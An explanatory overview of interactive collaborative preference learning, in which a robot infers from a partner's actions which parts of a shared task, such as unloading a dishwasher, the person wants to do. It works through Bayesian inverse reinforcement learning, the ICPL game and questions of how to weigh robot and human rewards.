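# Interactive collaborative preference learning: robots that learn a partner's preferences during a shared task

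## Rewards, policies and inference from behaviour

In interactive collaborative preference learning, a robot and a person carry out a task together. The robot knows the task but not how the person would like to share it, and has to learn this from the person's actions as they work. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can act to collect reward, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from an agent's actions.

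Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, illustrate the problem with a person and a robot unloading a dishwasher. The person does not trust the robot with glasses or china but is happy for it to unload the cutlery. The robot is best at plates, because they stand upright in the rack. The sensible split is for the robot to take the plates and cutlery and the person to take the glasses and the rest of the china. If the person has said nothing about this, the robot can work out the split only by observing what the person does. Zhao and colleagues use the term contribution preference for what a person wants to do, or not do, as their own part of the task. In this example, the person's distrust of the robot leads to a contribution preference for carrying the glasses.

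### States, actions and rewards

The state is the situation at one moment. In this task, it is which items are still in the rack and which are in the cupboard. An action is anything an agent can do from that state, such as taking a glass, taking a plate or waiting. A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state. For example, "take plates while there are any, then cutlery" is a fairly good policy for this robot.

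A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, with higher numbers for what someone wants. If carrying a glass has a reward of 2 for a person and carrying a plate has a reward of 0, that person would rather carry the glasses. The numbers express preferences in a form that a machine can calculate with. Zhao and colleagues suggest interpreting a low reward as a sign that the action is a strain on whoever performs it.

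An agent that considered only its next reward would plan badly. A robot that grabs the easiest plate now may block the person's way to the glasses for the next minute. Agents are therefore usually designed to maximise the discounted sum of rewards: the reward now, plus γ times the reward one step later, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per plate, putting away three plates in three steps is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the robot waits one step before starting, the same three plates are worth 2.44. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move, rather than ending early, as it might here if a phone call interrupted the task.

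A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. Transitions are probabilistic because the same action can have different outcomes, as when a wet glass sometimes slips. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If four glasses are left in the rack, the order in which the plates were removed doesn't matter. Every MDP has at least one optimal policy that assigns a fixed action to each state, and standard algorithms can find one if the number of states is manageable.

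An MDP has only one decision-maker. Any second agent has to be treated as part of the environment, with its fixed behaviour included in the transition function. Littman avoided this limitation by using Markov games, a model from game theory in which each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. Littman worked out only the case of two players with exactly opposed goals, tested it on a simplified version of soccer on a four-by-five grid, and acknowledged that this restriction left out cooperation.

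The kitchen task is a cooperative game. The person and the robot both do well if the rack is emptied and the person is content, so one shared reward can serve for the pair. They still have to coordinate, because neither gets far if both reach for the same plate at once. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that even players with identical rewards usually face several equilibria, meaning combinations of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Without some signal, neither can know which equilibrium the other will choose. For example, the robot could clear the top rack and the person the bottom one, or the other way round, and either arrangement works if both follow it.

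### From behaviour back to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal for it. The observer already knows the states, the actions and how the world responds.

Behaviour alone is rarely enough to identify a person's reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and that set is large. A person who takes a glass first may want to keep glass away from the robot, or may like to clear tall items before flat ones. Taking a glass is also optimal for someone with no preference, because every item earns the same reward.

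In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give an abstract example with four states. From one state, the expert's action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the expert's choice. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead of looking for a single answer. A robot's belief is such a distribution over the rewards its partner might have.

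To revise a belief, the robot needs to know how likely each action would be under each candidate reward. It could assume a partner who never errs, but then one careless grab at a plate would rule out the true candidate for good. The common alternative is the Boltzmann model:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · r(a))

Here r(a) is the reward of action a, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each action's exponential by the total for all available actions gives probabilities that add up to 1. When β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they pick the best action almost every time. People who choose in this way are called Boltzmann-rational.

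Adding 5 to every reward leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so only differences between rewards matter. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves them unchanged, so choices alone cannot separate how much a person cares from how carefully they choose. The robot's designer therefore has to fix β in advance or estimate it from other information.

Ramachandran and Amir put an action's long-run value in the exponent rather than its immediate reward. This value is the discounted sum of rewards the person can expect from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. The immediate reward is enough for a small example.

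### One update with numbers

The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each candidate after an action. It multiplies its prior belief in the candidate by the probability of the action under that candidate, then divides by the sum of these products over all candidates.

Suppose the robot considers three candidates: the person wants the glasses, doesn't mind, or wants the plates. It starts with beliefs of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 (invented numbers), perhaps because most people it has worked with did not mind. These starting beliefs are the prior, which includes whatever the robot knows before the first action. With β = 1 and only a glass and a plate to choose between, the person takes the glass.

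A person who wants the glasses takes a glass with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)). This is about 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Candidate | Reward for glass / plate | Belief before | Probability of a glass | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the glasses | 2 / 0 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.264 | 0.46 |
| Does not mind | 1 / 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.52 |
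| Wants the plates | 0 / 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.576, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. "Does not mind" is still the most probable, by a small margin. If the person then takes a second glass while plates are still available, repeating the calculation from the new beliefs gives 0.61, 0.39 and less than 0.01, so the robot now has some reason to leave the glasses alone.

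A more reliable partner would not speed up the learning much. Even if β were so large that a person who wants the glasses never touches a plate, the first glass would only make the two leading candidates equally likely, because someone with no preference takes a glass half the time. With an unreliable partner (β = 0.1), learning is slower, and the belief that the person wants the glasses rises only from 0.30 to 0.32.

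Multiplying the probabilities of each action is valid only if the person follows the same policy throughout, and Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person does. The example also leaves out the robot. In a real kitchen, the person may take a glass because the robot's arm is in front of the plates, and a usable model has to account for the robot's influence.

The basic method of updating a belief from behaviour is still in use. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build a Tetris shape out of blocks, and only the person knows which of two shapes is the goal. The robot revises its belief about the goal after each action the person takes.

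### How the problem took shape

The idea of a helper that does not know its partner's goal came from work on intelligent assistants. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described an assistant that watches someone pursue an unobserved goal and chooses its actions to lower the overall cost. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, introduced the hidden-goal MDP, in which the goal is the only thing the assistant cannot observe. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the model in detail in a journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper. The goal comes from a finite list, such as the dishes someone might cook or the folders they might open on a computer. The person and the assistant take turns, and the model treats the person's policy as fixed. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot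 Cross-Training*, studied preferences about how a pair should work. In their task, a person places screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to finish each screw before starting the next, while others want all the screws in place first. The pair trained in a virtual environment and swapped roles, so that the robot could learn how the person acts in one arrangement and how the person wants the robot to act in the other.

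Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the person as a player in a game, whereas Fern and colleagues had treated the person as part of the environment. In this game, known as CIRL, the human and robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it. Because the human's reward depends on how well the robot understands them, they have a reason to teach it, even if the task itself goes somewhat less well as a result. The paper contains the first published form of what later work, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calls an assistance game. Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes (2017), in *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, applied preference learning to joint tasks in which both partners can work at the same time, such as assembling a toolbox. They wanted to avoid a separate programming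 phase. Their robot starts from the known value of the task, adds a learned term for the person's preferences, and relies on the person to correct its wrong decisions.

Zhao and colleagues included the robot's own limits in the reward. Their game, Interactive Contribution Preference Learning (ICPL), combines a reward for the task, one for the robot and a hidden one for the person, and the robot learns from the person's ordinary actions during the task. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for making pizzas with a robot, but gives the robot no reward of its own, and the person's preference covers the whole collaboration, including the robot's actions. The person can also press buttons to mark a robot action as acceptable or not. Zhao's doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot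 Alignment* (2026), moves from adapting to partners towards robots that ask for help when they are uncertain and negotiate with the person over control.

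## What the robot and the person each know and do

Zhao and colleagues define ICPL as a Markov game between a robot, r, and a human, h. The full definition has seven parts:

M = ⟨S, {A_r, A_h}, T, {Θ_T, Θ_r, Θ_h}, R, P₀, γ⟩

Unlike an ordinary Markov game, ICPL has three separate sets of reward parameters and a rule about who sees which set. In the paper's main test task, a simulated person and a robot clear three objects from a shared workspace: one heavy and fragile, one heavy and sturdy, and one light and fragile.

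| Symbol | Meaning | In the clearing task |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Which of the three objects are still there, so 8 states |
| A_r, A_h | The actions open to the robot and to the human | The same four for each: clear one of the three objects, or do nothing |
| T | The transition function, which depends on both partners' actions | A heavy object goes only if both partners choose it |
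| Θ_T, Θ_r, Θ_h | The possible parameters of the task reward, the robot's individual reward and the human's individual reward | For the human, every ordering of four known values, so 24 candidates |
| R | The composite team reward, which both players try to maximise | The sum of the three rewards |
| P₀ | The probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters | All three objects present, with random individual rewards |
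| γ | The discount factor | Used when the robot plans ahead |

Θ is a set of possibilities, and θ is the one that holds in a particular game. Each θ is a list of numbers that determines a reward function. In the dishwasher example, θ_h could be "2 for a glass, 0 for a plate".

Each partner has four actions, which makes 16 possible pairs, and T covers every pair in every state. Doing nothing counts as an action, so the robot can also learn from a person who waits. The state has to contain everything that affects what can happen next. In a second test task, a simplified space battle, one partner acts as bait while the other shoots. Neither can shoot before moving into position, so the state must also record who is in position.

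### One step of the game

A game begins with a draw from P₀, which fixes the starting state and all three parameters. The person sees θ_T, θ_r and θ_h, while the robot sees only θ_T and θ_r. The robot also knows Θ_h, the set of preferences the person might have, but not which of them this person has.

Suppose the dishwasher holds two glasses and two plates. Both partners look at the rack and choose an item at the same moment, each without seeing the other's choice. The person takes a glass and the robot takes a plate. One glass and one plate are left, and each partner has seen what the other did. The team has earned a reward for this step, but neither partner sees how much. They continue until the rack is empty, and they learn the team's total reward only then.

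Withholding the reward at each step matters mainly for the robot. If the robot saw that reward, it could subtract the task reward and its own reward, both of which it knows, to get the person's reward for taking a glass. The person could work out the total anyway, because they know all three parameters and see both actions.

The robot learns much less from the total at the end, which is an undiscounted sum. Suppose the person has taken two glasses and a plate, and 4 points remain after the robot subtracts the points it already knows about. The person could get 2 points from each glass and 0 from the plate, or 1 from each glass and 2 from the plate. Zhao and colleagues' learning methods update the robot's belief only from the person's actions, not from the total.

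The robot and the person choose at the same moment, so the person can't react to the robot's choice in that step. The robot influences the person only through the next state. If it takes the last plate now, it will learn nothing about the person's preference for plates from their next choice.

Other models have the partners take turns. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person moves first and the robot sees the move before acting, so it can use what the move reveals immediately, while an ICPL robot has to wait until the next step. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, also use turns in a cooking task, to balance how much each partner does. Real kitchen work doesn't exactly fit either turn-taking or simultaneous moves, since people and robots start and finish their actions at different times.

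The order in which the robot and the person act also limits which methods carry over from one model to another. Zhao and colleagues compared their robot with one based on an earlier solution to CIRL, in which the person sees the robot's action before choosing. The person can't do this in ICPL, so their simulated person had to consider every action the robot might choose.

### What the definition takes for granted

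The person's preference, θ_h, comes from P₀ at the start of the game and stays fixed until the end, so the game can't represent someone who likes carrying glasses but tires of it after the tenth. Like Ramachandran and Amir, Zhao and colleagues also assume that the person follows one policy throughout. Similar assumptions are still common. Ghose and colleagues let a person do the steps of a dish in several orders, but assume that the person doesn't switch dishes halfway through.

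The robot also starts with a complete list of candidate rewards. In the clearing task, it knows the four values in the person's reward and only has to work out which value belongs to which action, so the true answer is always one of 24 orderings. A robot in someone's home would not have this information, which makes learning much easier.

Related games can have much longer lists of candidates. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. By their count, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Their assistant can't check the candidates one by one, so it uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards. The hidden goals are buildings, though, not preferences about who does what.

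Another assumption is that the person knows the robot's constraints. Someone with no preference may take the glasses because they know the robot is bad at handling them. The robot knows that the person knows this, so it should not treat the choice as strong evidence that the person likes handling glasses.

Both partners see the whole state and every action. A real robot may lose sight of the person's hands or confuse a glass with a cup. Ghose and colleagues assume this full view in their cooking task and drop the assumption only in a separate game of hide-and-seek.

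### Neighbouring settings

In several other models, a robot also works with a partner it doesn't fully understand. In one of them, ad hoc teamwork, it cooperates with unfamiliar partners with no chance to agree on roles or train together beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drop-in soccer, a match among players who are mostly strangers. The newcomer knows the game but has to find out how the others play.

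| Setting | What is hidden, and who knows it | Whose reward counts | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The parameters of the shared reward; the human knows them | The human's, which the robot shares | Both, at every step |
| ICPL (Zhao and colleagues) | The human's individual reward; the human knows it | The team's, which combines task, robot and human rewards | Both, at the same moment, with no fixed division of the work |
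| Fixed roles (Candon and colleagues) | How much the human cares about each feature of the collaboration; the human knows this | The task's and the human's; the robot has none of its own | Both, at the same moment, each in a set role |
| Unfamiliar partner, known reward (Mirsky and colleagues) | How the partner behaves; the partner knows this | The common task's | Both, but the designer controls only the robot |

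Formally, ICPL is nearly a special case of CIRL. As in CIRL, the human and the robot maximise a single reward function, and only the human can see its one unknown part, θ_h. But ICPL's composite reward also represents the robot's own constraints, and a strong constraint can outweigh a mild preference. If the robot is very likely to break glasses, the best plan for the team may leave the person carrying glasses they would rather not carry.

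In Candon and colleagues' pizza task, the robot passes the ingredients and the person assembles the pizza, and these roles are fixed before the task starts. The robot has to learn how the person wants the work done, such as whether the cheese goes on before the sauce or how many ingredients may be on the shared workspace at once. An ICPL robot, by contrast, has to learn which parts of the job the person wants to do.

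ICPL is harder to distinguish from ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to have individual objectives that don't conflict with the common task, and such a teammate closely resembles an ICPL partner. They call the special case where all players have identical rewards zero-shot coordination. Ad hoc teamwork usually assumes the task is known, and *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still takes a task, expressed as a reward, as an input. But *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) drops that assumption, so the table describes only the standard version of ad hoc teamwork.

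### Four borderline cases

A robot that only fetches things on request is outside ICPL. *Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) describes assistance as a relationship in which the robot chooses its own actions but the user sets the goal. It calls a robot reactive if it acts on an explicit command. A reactive robot doesn't need to infer from the person's work what they would like to do themselves, because the person's request specifies which part they want to hand over.

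*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a fetching robot that handles vague requests, such as a university receptionist's "assist the student". The robot watches the user during the day, and a model that handles both images and text estimates how physically and mentally demanding each task is. A classifier then compares the tasks the user does alone with those they hand over. If a user keeps handing over tasks that involve walking, the robot becomes more likely to offer to escort the student. This comes close to learning a contribution preference from ordinary behaviour, but the robot still waits for a request and lets the user choose from its suggestions, and it ranks the options without including any reward for the robot.

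ICPL also excludes people who only watch and rate videos of a robot, because they take no action in the task from which the robot could infer their preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly distinguish assistance games, where the human acts in the same environment as the assistant, from training from human feedback, where the human provides ratings from outside. The ratings would also show what the person wants the robot to do, whereas the human term in ICPL depends only on the human's own actions. Candon and colleagues' study is much closer to ICPL because its participants made the pizzas as well as pressing feedback buttons.

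A robot and a person lifting a heavy box together fit the definition of ICPL, but the robot learns from the person's action only if the person has a real choice. If lifting the box is the only useful action, every candidate reward predicts it and the robot learns nothing. The clearing task involves joint lifting with a choice, since two of its three objects need both partners. If the person chooses the heavy, fragile object and the robot chooses something else, the object stays where it is. That step accomplishes nothing, but the robot has still seen what the person tried to do. Two human workers don't fit the definition, because each may have a preference that the other can't see, and in ICPL only one partner lacks information.

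Nikolaidis and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a person and a robot carried a table together and the person might want to turn it the opposite way from the robot's plan. The robot didn't know how willing the person was to adapt. It followed a stubborn partner and guided a flexible one towards its own plan. In their terms, a robot can be an assistant that adopts the human's reward, or an equal partner that maximises its own. An ICPL robot is somewhere in between, because both partners' rewards count towards the same total.

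The definition assumes that the person sees θ_r, so it excludes a robot whose limits the person doesn't know. This assumption probably fails most often. According to *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), people tend to assume that a robot has the same field of view as a human. In one session reported in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a person twice refused a robot's request for help, and the robot's estimated probability that they would help next time fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. This is only one session, but it suggests that the robot had mistaken a lack of information for unwillingness. An ICPL robot could make a similar mistake. If the person leaves the glasses for the robot because they think it is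 good at handling them, the robot may conclude that the person dislikes carrying glasses.

Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, modelled this problem directly by reversing the roles in CIRL. Their robot knows the true rewards and has no hidden human preference to learn, while the person starts with a mistaken idea of the rewards. In one example, the robot can't lift a distant bottle because it is full of water. After seeing the robot try and fail, the person may learn to empty the bottle first, so it can be worth having the robot fail early on purpose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that keeping the robot's reward separate from the person's would make it easy to extend ICPL to people who don't know the robot's constraints, but they did not test this. The robot would then need a second belief, about what the person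 thinks it can do.

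## The composite team reward

Zhao and colleagues write ICPL's composite team reward as

R = C(R_T(s, a_r, a_h, s′), R_r(s, a_r, s′), R_h(s, a_h, s′))

where s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and a_r and a_h are the robot's and the human's actions. R_T is the task reward, R_r is the robot's individual reward and R_h is the human's individual reward. The function C combines them. The definition allows any C, but in the experiments it is a plain sum, so each step earns R_T + R_r + R_h.

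The task reward takes both partners' actions as input because some results, such as clearing a heavy object, require both partners to act. Each partner's individual reward takes only that partner's action. A person carrying a glass gets the same individual reward whether the robot is carrying a plate or standing still.

Zhao and colleagues suggest reading the individual rewards as negative costs. A robot with a two-finger gripper has trouble picking up smooth objects such as bowls and glass cups, and may drop and shatter them. Picking one up therefore has a high cost for that robot and a low individual reward. A low reward doesn't have to be negative, and in the clearing task all the values lie between 1 and 10.

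Turning rewards into penalties by subtracting a constant from each one doesn't affect the ranking of plans with the same number of actions, but it can change whether a short plan beats a long one. Extra actions then lower the total instead of raising it. Zhao and colleagues also subtract 1 point from the team's reward at each step, which penalizes slow plans.

### One plate and one glass

Suppose one plate and one glass are left in the dishwasher, and the task reward is 2 for each item put away. The robot's gripper holds glasses better than plates, so its individual reward is 5 for the glass and 3 for the plate (all these numbers are invented). In plan X, the human takes the glass and the robot takes the plate. In plan Y, they swap. The table shows the sum of the task, robot and human rewards, in that order, for three different people.

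| Human | Reward for plate / glass | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 9 | 4 + 3 + 9 = **16** | 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 |
| B | 6 / 4 | 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 | 4 + 5 + 6 = **15** |
| C | 4 / 5 | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 4 + 5 + 4 = **13** |

Humans A and B each get the item they prefer. Human C would rather carry the glass but gets the plate, because the robot's term changes which plan scores highest. Without that term, plan X would win 9 to 8.

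Both plans empty the rack, so the task reward is 4 either way. The better plan therefore gives the glass to whichever partner gains more from having it instead of the plate. The robot gains 2 points, human A gains 7 and human C gains 1. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the same comparison with their space battle. In one case, the human strongly prefers to be the bait and the robot only slightly prefers it, so the best plan is for the human to be the bait.

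### The sum needs a common unit

Human C's numbers, 4 and 5, represent a mild preference for the glass. The numbers 8 and 10 could represent the same preference on a different scale, just as a distance can be given in miles or kilometres. But doubling C's numbers gives a tie at 17, and tripling them makes plan X win, 22 to 21, even though neither C's feelings nor the robot's gripper has changed. The sum is meaningful only if a point for the person is worth the same as a point for the robot.

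In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, both partners' individual rewards are on the same scale. The robot's rewards are the human's four values in a random order, so neither partner can have larger rewards overall. The formula has no explicit weights, but the sizes of the rewards make who does what count for much more than the task reward. Clearing a heavy object earns 2 points minus the step cost of 1, while the individual rewards average 5.5, so the two partners together earn about 11 points for the same lift.

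Economists have long had the same difficulty adding up the wellbeing of different people. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote Luce and Raiffa's 1957 remark that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to compare their units. Caradonna and Raines define a general version of such a thing. Suppose that giving anyone t more units of some good always raises their utility by t. A utility difference of t then means the same for everyone, and adding utilities makes sense.

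In a kitchen, this good might be time. If the person would accept 20 seconds of extra work to carry the glass instead of the plate, and the robot needs 40 seconds longer for the plate than for the glass, plan Y is better by 20 seconds. This assumes that a lost second counts the same for the person and the robot. Caradonna and Raines find that several units are sometimes possible, that they generally lead to different social rankings, and that choosing among them requires further economic or normative considerations.

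Another approach is a rule that ignores the scale of each partner's numbers. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a strategic reason for rescaling, which is to stop one party from dominating the sum by reporting very large numbers. The paper notes that Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' utilities, doesn't depend on scale. These rules give three different answers for human C.

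| Rule | C's numbers as given | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the three terms | Y, 13 to 12 | Tie at 17 | X, 22 to 21 |
| Count 1 for each partner's better plan and 0 for the worse one, then add | Tie at 1 | Tie at 1 | Tie at 1 |
| Multiply the two individual rewards | Y, 20 to 15 | Y, 40 to 30 | Y, 60 to 45 |

Rescaling to 0 and 1 discards the strength of each preference. With two plans and two partners who disagree, it always produces a tie, even for human A, who minds much more than the robot does. Multiplication keeps some of that information, but its result depends on where each scale's zero is. If we subtract 3 from both of C's numbers, leaving 1 and 2, plan X wins by 6 to 5, although the plain sum still favours Y. Caradonna and Raines show that adding expected utilities, rescaling them before adding, and multiplying them (which becomes adding after taking logarithms)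 are all sums in different units, so each rule still involves choosing a unit.

The person's behaviour could reveal the right scale, but only if the person maximises the team's total. If they take the glass even though the robot would gain 2 points from having it, their own gain must be more than 2. But someone who has never thought about the robot's points might also take the glass, and the robot would overestimate how much they value it.

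### Who sets the weights

In most of these models, the designer sets the weights. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) does so openly, for a vehicle that meets a pedestrian:

U_total = cos(φ) · U_self + sin(φ) · U_other

At φ = 0° the reward includes only the vehicle's own objective, and at 90° only the pedestrian's. The designers used angles in between so that the vehicle would yield where necessary to avoid danger. If the kitchen robot used this formula with human C's original numbers, it would choose plan X only above about 63°, where the person's reward counts more than twice as much as the robot's.

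A team can also work without a shared total reward. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reviews a study in which the robot aimed for productivity and the person aimed for low stress, which the system estimated from an electrocardiogram. Each could adapt to the other's goal or refuse to. A learning algorithm favoured roles that brought the pair closer to an equilibrium. Nobody had to express stress in units of productivity, because the robot and the person each compared only their own outcomes.

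This wouldn't settle the case of human C, though. If neither partner gets an item that both reach for, plans X and Y are both equilibria, because whoever has the plate would gain nothing by reaching for the glass. Choosing between the plans still requires comparing the two partners' gains or using a convention, such as letting the person go first.

### Whether the robot's reward is an interest or a cost

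The right weight for the robot's term also depends on what the term represents. It could stand for losses to people. Stuart Russell, in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Russell compares the robot with an employee working for an employer's benefit, except that "the robot has no interests of its own". On this view, the robot's low reward for a plate represents the chipped plates, repairs and delays that people have to bear. CIRL, which Russell developed with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has no separate robot term, but a person's own reward can include their dislike of chipped plates.

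The cost reading makes the weighting easier in a private kitchen, because the person who carries the glasses also owns the plates and can decide how much inconvenience a chipped plate is worth. In a hotel, a kitchen worker is inconvenienced and the owner pays for the plates, so the weighting again involves comparing two people's preferences. Russell lists such comparisons among the open problems for machines whose actions affect more than one person.

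The other answer is that an artificial agent might have interests that count for their own sake. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some existing systems, called artificial language agents, have wellbeing according to a wide range of theories of mind and wellbeing, even if they are not conscious. It doesn't claim to prove this, but argues that the uncertainty alone should change how people treat them. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) suggests that concern for the welfare of learning agents could favour training them with rewards rather than punishments, as it does for dogs and horses.

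Even on this view, a robot's reward numbers would be a poor measure of its welfare. The 2014 paper acknowledges that the boundary between positive and negative welfare is unclear for simple systems, and gives the example of a pole-balancing agent whose rewards are never above zero. In the plate-and-glass example, subtracting 10 from both of the robot's rewards would make them negative without changing which plan it chose, and it would be hard to argue that the robot was now suffering.

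In ICPL, the robots' individual rewards are better read as costs than as interests. Zhao and colleagues describe them as soft constraints that a robot's capabilities may dictate, and the simulations use random values. The distinction matters because someone has to choose the numbers. A manufacturer that wanted to reduce wear on its robots could multiply their individual rewards by four. Plan Y would then win by 26 to 25 even for human A, who strongly prefers the glass. People can check costs against repair bills and breakages, but they have no comparable way to check numbers that represent a robot's interests.

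### Separate terms or one lumped reward

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could, in theory, learn the human's and the robot's individual terms as one reward function. The person's behaviour reflects both. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the terms separate.

One reason is that the robot can pass on what it learns to another robot. Suppose human C gets a new robot that is better with plates, with rewards of 5 for the plate and 3 for the glass. C's preference hasn't changed, but plan X now wins by 14 to 11, so the best action for C is different. A robot that has learned C's own values, 4 and 5, can work this out before C touches anything, but one that has learned only that plan Y earned 13 and plan X earned 12 would hand C the plate again.

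The terms may also need different descriptions of the state. For instance, the robot's constraint might depend on time while the person's preference doesn't. With separate terms, only the robot's part of the model needs to include time.

Keeping the terms separate also helps when people don't know the robot's constraints. If human C knows about the robot's gripper, they take the plate for the sake of the team. Otherwise, they compare 9 for the glass with 8 for the plate and take the glass. With separate terms, the robot can explain both actions with the same preference by leaving its own term out of its model of the uninformed person. A robot that learned one lumped reward would probably infer that the actions came from two people with different preferences.

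Still, a lumped reward has some advantages. The designer doesn't need to choose a combination function or work out how to weigh a dropped glass against a person's annoyance. A lumped reward can also represent preferences that a sum of separate terms leaves out, such as liking to carry glasses only while the robot stays away from the rack. And if the same person and robot always work together, they need only the total reward to choose their actions.

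The main disadvantage of a composite reward is that the robot has more to learn. In the clearing task, a fully general reward could give each of the 16 pairs of actions a different value in every state, whereas the human's individual reward has only four values. Zhao and colleagues tested a lumped baseline, which learned one reward for the partners' joint actions using a method based on maximum entropy IRL, a standard way to learn rewards from demonstrations. In a pilot study with people, it did worse than both of their own methods. This doesn't show that lumping was the cause, because the baseline also used a different learning method and needed successful demonstrations before it could start.

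### Other ways to divide the reward

Candon and colleagues divide the reward for their pizza task into a goal and a preference:

R = R_goal + γ · R_pref

In this formula γ is the weight of the preference, not a discount factor, and the designer chooses it for each kind of task. Candon and colleagues separate the two parts because neglecting the goal may be worse than violating a preference, and because both partners know the goal while only the person knows the preference. The preference consists of eight weights, w, for features such as putting the cheese on before the sauce. The same weights apply to both partners' actions:

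R_pref = w · φ_R(s, a_R) + w · φ_H(s, a_H)

Here φ_R and φ_H describe how each partner's action affects the features. Because the weights are shared, the robot can directly apply what it learns from the person to its own work. For example, if the person puts the cheese on first, the robot should pass the cheese first. In ICPL, by contrast, learning that someone likes carrying glasses affects the robot's own choice only through the team's total reward.

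Shared weights are less useful for deciding who does what. If handling a glass is worth 5 and handling a plate is worth 4 no matter who does it, plans X and Y both earn 9. A designer could add a feature for "the human handles a glass", but Candon and colleagues don't need one because each partner's role is fixed. They also assume that the preference never conflicts with the goal. If a plan fully satisfies both, it is the best one for any positive γ. The value of γ still affects learning because it determines how strongly the preference influences the person's choices.

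Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, use a different division in a system called COIL, which plans when a robot should ask for help. In one of their tasks, a robot and a person pack objects from a conveyor into bins. The reward for each task has a safety part, which penalises accidents such as dropping an object, and a hidden preference part, which measures how well the robot's actions match what the user wants. Examples include putting a plate on the right shelf and keeping the robot's fingers out of a mug. The overall objective then subtracts the costs of the work:

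J = Σ (r_safe + r_pref − c_query − c_rob)

The query cost, c_query, covers the person's effort in doing a task, teaching a skill or answering a question about preferences. A fixed cost, c_rob, applies when the robot does the task. Both partners' work therefore counts as a cost. The robot has to learn how the person wants it to handle a mug, but it doesn't learn whether the person would enjoy handling it themselves.

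In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), the preference is about the team's results. A person searches a town for threats, and a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the armoured robot protects the person but takes time. The human and the recommending robot each have their own reward:

R = −w_health · (health lost) − w_time · (time lost)

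The person's two weights add up to 1, so they can't double both. Suppose going in unprotected has an expected health penalty of 3 and deploying the armoured robot has a time penalty of 4 (these numbers are also invented). With equal weights, the penalties become 1.5 and 2, so going in unprotected is better. For someone with a health weight of 0.8, they become 2.4 and 0.8, so using the armoured robot is better. The weights are only meaningful once the designer has decided how much injury equals one unit of lost time.

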